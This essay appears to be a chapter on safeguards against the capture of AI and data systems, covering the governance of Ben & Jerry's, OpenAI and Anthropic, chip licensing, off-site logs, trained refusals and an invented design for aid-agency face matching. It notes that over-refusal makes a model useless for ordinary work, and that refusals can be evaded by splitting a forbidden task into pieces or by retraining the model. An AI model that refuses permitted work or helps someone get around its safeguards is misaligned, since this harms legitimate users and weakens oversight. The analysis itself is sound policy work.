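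The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a long test of whether terms negotiated at a sale can last. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) presents the case as a warning to AI companies.

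For about two decades the Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Fried and Reiter point out that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted.

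Unilever could do this without repealing the directors' powers because it had kept the operational side of the business. A restriction on a model could fail in the same way if the guardians control the usage policy while the owner controls the computers and the customer contracts.

Undoing the restriction was expensive. Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and its chief executive resigned. The dispute probably explains only part of these losses and the resignation, because Unilever had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for a drug company's consumer business. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The twenty quiet years are hard to judge because outsiders don't know how often the directors got their way. The arrangement at least lasted long enough to force an open fight with a much larger owner.

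### Guardians inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both give power over their boards to people whom investors do not choose. These people are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit when the two conflict.

At OpenAI, the guardians were the directors of the non-profit that controlled the business. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full legal authority to do so, but about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still dispute the reasons for the dismissal.

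This is Hart's exception in practice. The directors held the legal right to decide, but the decision depended on the staff because they were hard to replace. Employees with this kind of power could protect people from a bad owner, if enough of them objected to the owner's plans. In 2023 the staff used it to restore a chief executive, and many of them held shares that would have become worthless if the company had collapsed.

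In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have reduced its non-profit to a shareholder without control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the change, because state law protects charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office said that the state had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used the assets for their intended purpose. The restriction on charitable assets held because outsiders with legal power enforced it, and OpenAI could not replace them.

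As Fried and Reiter explain, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements. Its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. The attorneys general can step in if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

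The OpenAI Foundation could sell its 26% stake in the company and still control the board through a single special share, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

These powers depend on the Foundation being willing to oppose the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, says that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. To oppose the company, those nine would have to overrule decisions they made as its directors. The attorneys general also made a concession in the settlement by letting OpenAI remove its cap on investors' profits. Fried told Fortune (2026) that it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to help it go public.

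Anthropic chose its structure without a charity regulator to satisfy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the original design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

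Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" because it lets investors remove guardians who do too much damage. After what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, they expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy it. They acknowledge that it also makes the guardians less able to carry out their mission. The switch is a weak point in protecting against capture, because a buyer with enough shares could use it to remove the guardians.

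The structure changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects most directors. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees hold shares that vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, an outside investor can no longer capture the company just by buying shares, but the trust offers less protection against the founders.

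Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting. If someone not bound by the company's mission acquires the trust's special shares, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

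Outsiders have fewer ways to enforce Anthropic's arrangement than OpenAI's. In the original design, the company and certain groups of long-term shareholders could enforce the trust, but a person who had been found using Claude could not. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). However, a listed company must report changes to its charter, so the public should now hear of some changes soon after they happen.

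Neither structure deals with individual uses. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management. Anthropic must notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through the directors it elected, but no public conflict has yet shown whether it would.

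Guardians also protect against only some routes to capture. They can resist a new investor or an impatient chief executive, but a government that can lawfully order the company to act can give the same order to the guardians. Fried and Reiter expect that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will take any profitable work those companies refuse.

### Locks in hardware, and logs kept elsewhere

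A hardware licence would put the restriction in the chip rather than in a document. In a typical proposal, an AI chip runs at full speed only while it holds a digitally signed licence that expires after, say, a month. If an army seizes the data centre, the issuer stops renewing the licence, and the chips slow down when it expires. Chips that can prove which software they are running already exist, and some can keep a model's weights encrypted outside the processor, but a full licensing system for AI chips is mostly a proposal.

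When the Soviet Union broke up, a large part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the codes needed to use the weapons. Some analysts thought Ukrainian engineers could have bypassed the codes within a year or two. The codes allowed time for negotiations, and Ukraine gave up the weapons by 1996. A lock can probably do no more than delay a capable state that has physical possession of the weapons.

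A chip licence can restrict who uses a chip and how much, but it can hardly restrict the purpose, because the chip performs the same arithmetic whether a model is reading pension letters or looking for members of a congregation. Licensing also makes the issuer a target, since whoever captured it could switch off the chips that hospitals and newspapers use as well as those that persecutors use.

Logs help with the last of the four questions, though they do not stop misuse. Each entry should be sent off site as soon as it is made, because a new principal can edit anything kept on site. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the one before it, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later one. The new principal can still cut the connection, but the missing entries would warn whoever receives the log. The log must not identify the people operators searched for in a form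 that others can read, or it becomes another register worth stealing.

An auditor who finds a problem needs someone to act on it. In 2015 Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, ordered a technical review of the national identity system, which found problems with data security and testing. When Human Rights Watch later asked donors and contractors what risks they had assessed, only one company gave a substantive reply, and it did not allow its reply to be published. Reviews like these would have been more useful if the donors had published them and made further payments depend on fixing the problems.

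### Refusals trained into the model

Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that can respond to the content of a request. How long they last depends on which party is taken over. If a hostile council takes over a customer that uses a hosted model, the refusals stay in force because the council can't retrain the model. If a hostile owner takes over the developer, they last until the next round of training. With open weights, they last until someone modifies the model to remove them.

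A model's refusal may also restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces clerks and soldiers. A model could decline to sort residents by religion or to plan the arrest of a parliament. Every copy would decline at once, and the model would be more dependable than a frightened official. But if the training has a flaw, every copy shares it, whereas some human officials will object even when most do not.

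The developer also has to decide what the model should refuse. Some legal scholars propose *law-following AI*, agents trained to refuse serious illegal acts even when their principal orders them, much as the law expects of a human official. This has an advantage over a company's own list of forbidden uses, because legislatures make the rules and can change them. It would be most useful against someone who seizes power unlawfully or an official who exceeds their authority. An agent checking ICE's request for 1.28 million addresses might have rejected every entry without a real address.

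Persecutors often make the law. The Germans registered Dutch Jews by decree, and Congress changed the census law before the Census Bureau supplied names. A model that followed the laws in force would have helped in both cases. Developers could instead tie the model to constitutional rights or to a few international prohibitions, such as the ban on genocide. Someone would then have to decide which law prevails when laws conflict, and a new government would call that choice political.

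A model also has only part of the context for a request. Listing everyone over seventy on one street is the same task whether the list will be used for a flood rescue or an expulsion, and a careful principal can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. A model that refuses whenever it is unsure becomes useless for ordinary work, and customers press for fewer refusals. Training is therefore better suited to blocking blatantly forbidden requests than to enforcing a mandate.

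### An invented case: face matching for food aid

Suppose an aid agency feeds 400,000 displaced people in a country whose government is losing a civil war. Some people collect two rations, and the agency considers using a face-matching model to stop them. It estimates that it gives out 12,000 duplicate rations a month, which cost $120,000 at $10 each.

The agency first has to choose between a one-to-one check, which compares a person's face with the picture on their own card, and a one-to-many search, which compares it with every face on file. Only the search can find someone who has registered twice, but it requires a central gallery of faces. A soldier with access to that gallery could photograph a stranger at a checkpoint and learn who they were.

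The one-to-one check is much harder to use to hunt people down. The rebels would have to build their own gallery, and people would notice. The agency could ink people's fingers on distribution days and accept some remaining fraud. On these numbers that seems the better choice, unless the lost food means other people go hungry.

If the donors insist on a search for duplicates, however, the agency has to protect the gallery. The model itself is not the main danger, because the rebels can get face-matching software elsewhere. Training the model to refuse would not help, because it produces a similarity score and has no information about the purpose of the search.

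One arrangement keeps the biometric gallery abroad, encrypted, and searches it only when someone registers. Three of five key holders must approve each day's searches. None of them lives in the country, and no more than two live under any one government. Local staff have no password to give up. In Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch, regional offices could see only their own region's identity records, but authorised staff in Kabul could see everyone's. That division therefore gave little protection once Kabul had fallen.

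The handheld readers need some data to work without a connection. The US military's newer scanners in Afghanistan stored less than the old ones but still held profiles of local people who worked on American projects. The agency's readers therefore hold records of only the 2,000 people due at one site that day, and they erase their key after 24 hours unless the office abroad renews it. Rebels who seize a reader before the key is erased could expose 0.5% of the people on file. They could expose more by seizing many readers on the same morning.

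Before starting work, the agency signs an agreement that the host government will receive totals but no faces or names. A new government could ignore the agreement, so the agency doesn't count on it. It still helps guard against drift under the present government, which may want to look for deserters in the camps.

The agency also decides in advance what will trigger a shutdown, because staff in a crisis tend to keep putting the decision off. If it loses contact with two of its four regional offices, or the front comes within 100 kilometres of the capital, the office abroad stops all searches. Thirty days later it erases the gallery's key unless three holders vote to keep it. The delay gives the holders time to recognise a false alarm and avoid registering everyone again, which would take about 33,000 hours at five minutes per person, or eight weeks for 100 workers. Meanwhile the agency distributes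 food with paper cards, and accepts that some people will collect twice.

When the agency withdraws, staff count the readers and report any that are missing. The logs kept abroad show which readers requested a renewal after the evacuation, and from which site. The agency then tells people what it held and what it may have lost, so that anyone in danger can go into hiding. Human Rights Watch urged those responsible for the Afghan systems to make this kind of disclosure.

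Some risks remain. The rebels may detain local workers and refuse to believe they have no access. People still carry cards that show they lived in a camp. And if the new government takes over food distribution, it can make everyone register again to eat. The agency's precautions would not prevent that, but they would deny the government a finished list in its first weeks, when many of the people in most danger are trying to leave.

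### Should one government be able to bind the next?

Most of these arrangements constrain a good successor as well as a bad one. A strict rule on the use of the pension register, for example, can keep a new council from finding frail residents in a flood. The voters who adopted the rule may be dead by then, and it is not obvious why they should have more say than the living.

The objection is stronger when a company imposes the restriction. Voters never chose Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors. Fried and Reiter, concerned mainly with investors, describe such guardians as "answerable to nobody but themselves". A citizen could make the same complaint when a public office depends on software that a company has trained to refuse certain requests.

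One reply is to forbid a few acts and allow everything else. A rule against using the register to expel or arrest people for their religion still lets the council use it to send help in a flood. Narrow rules have gaps, since their drafters cannot foresee every kind of persecution. But they are easier to defend, because a legitimate government gives up little by obeying them. Most democratic constitutions already limit what a majority may do to a minority.

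Review dates address a different part of the complaint by giving each generation a say. But if the restriction lapses every ten years unless the council renews it, a hostile council may be in office when the date comes and let it lapse. It is safer to put the expiry date on the capability, so that the register's congregation column would be deleted after ten years unless the council voted to keep it and explained why.

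The town could also allow changes at any time but require several bodies to agree. Sweden amends its constitution through two identical votes in parliament with a general election between them, so voters can react before the change takes effect. For the register, the town might require two council votes and the consent of a regional court. As with the key holders, this works only if the same party does not control both bodies. The court could also use its veto to block a good reform.

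The safeguards differ in how much they restrict later voters. If a town never records religion, its successors can still debate the question, pass a law and collect the data themselves. Similarly, a developer that declines to sell a surveillance tool leaves the government free to build one or buy it elsewhere. A remote lock on equipment the government already relies on is much harder to justify, because an outsider could then disable a public service that voters had approved. Such a lock needs a public mandate and a court that can overrule whoever holds the code.

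In an emergency, two votes and an election would take too long. The rule could let the council use the register immediately for a rescue, provided that an outside body is told the same day and the permission ends after a week. The end date matters as much as the permission, because persecutors also declare emergencies. Congress opened the census records in 1942 for use in the war effort, and they stayed open until 1947.
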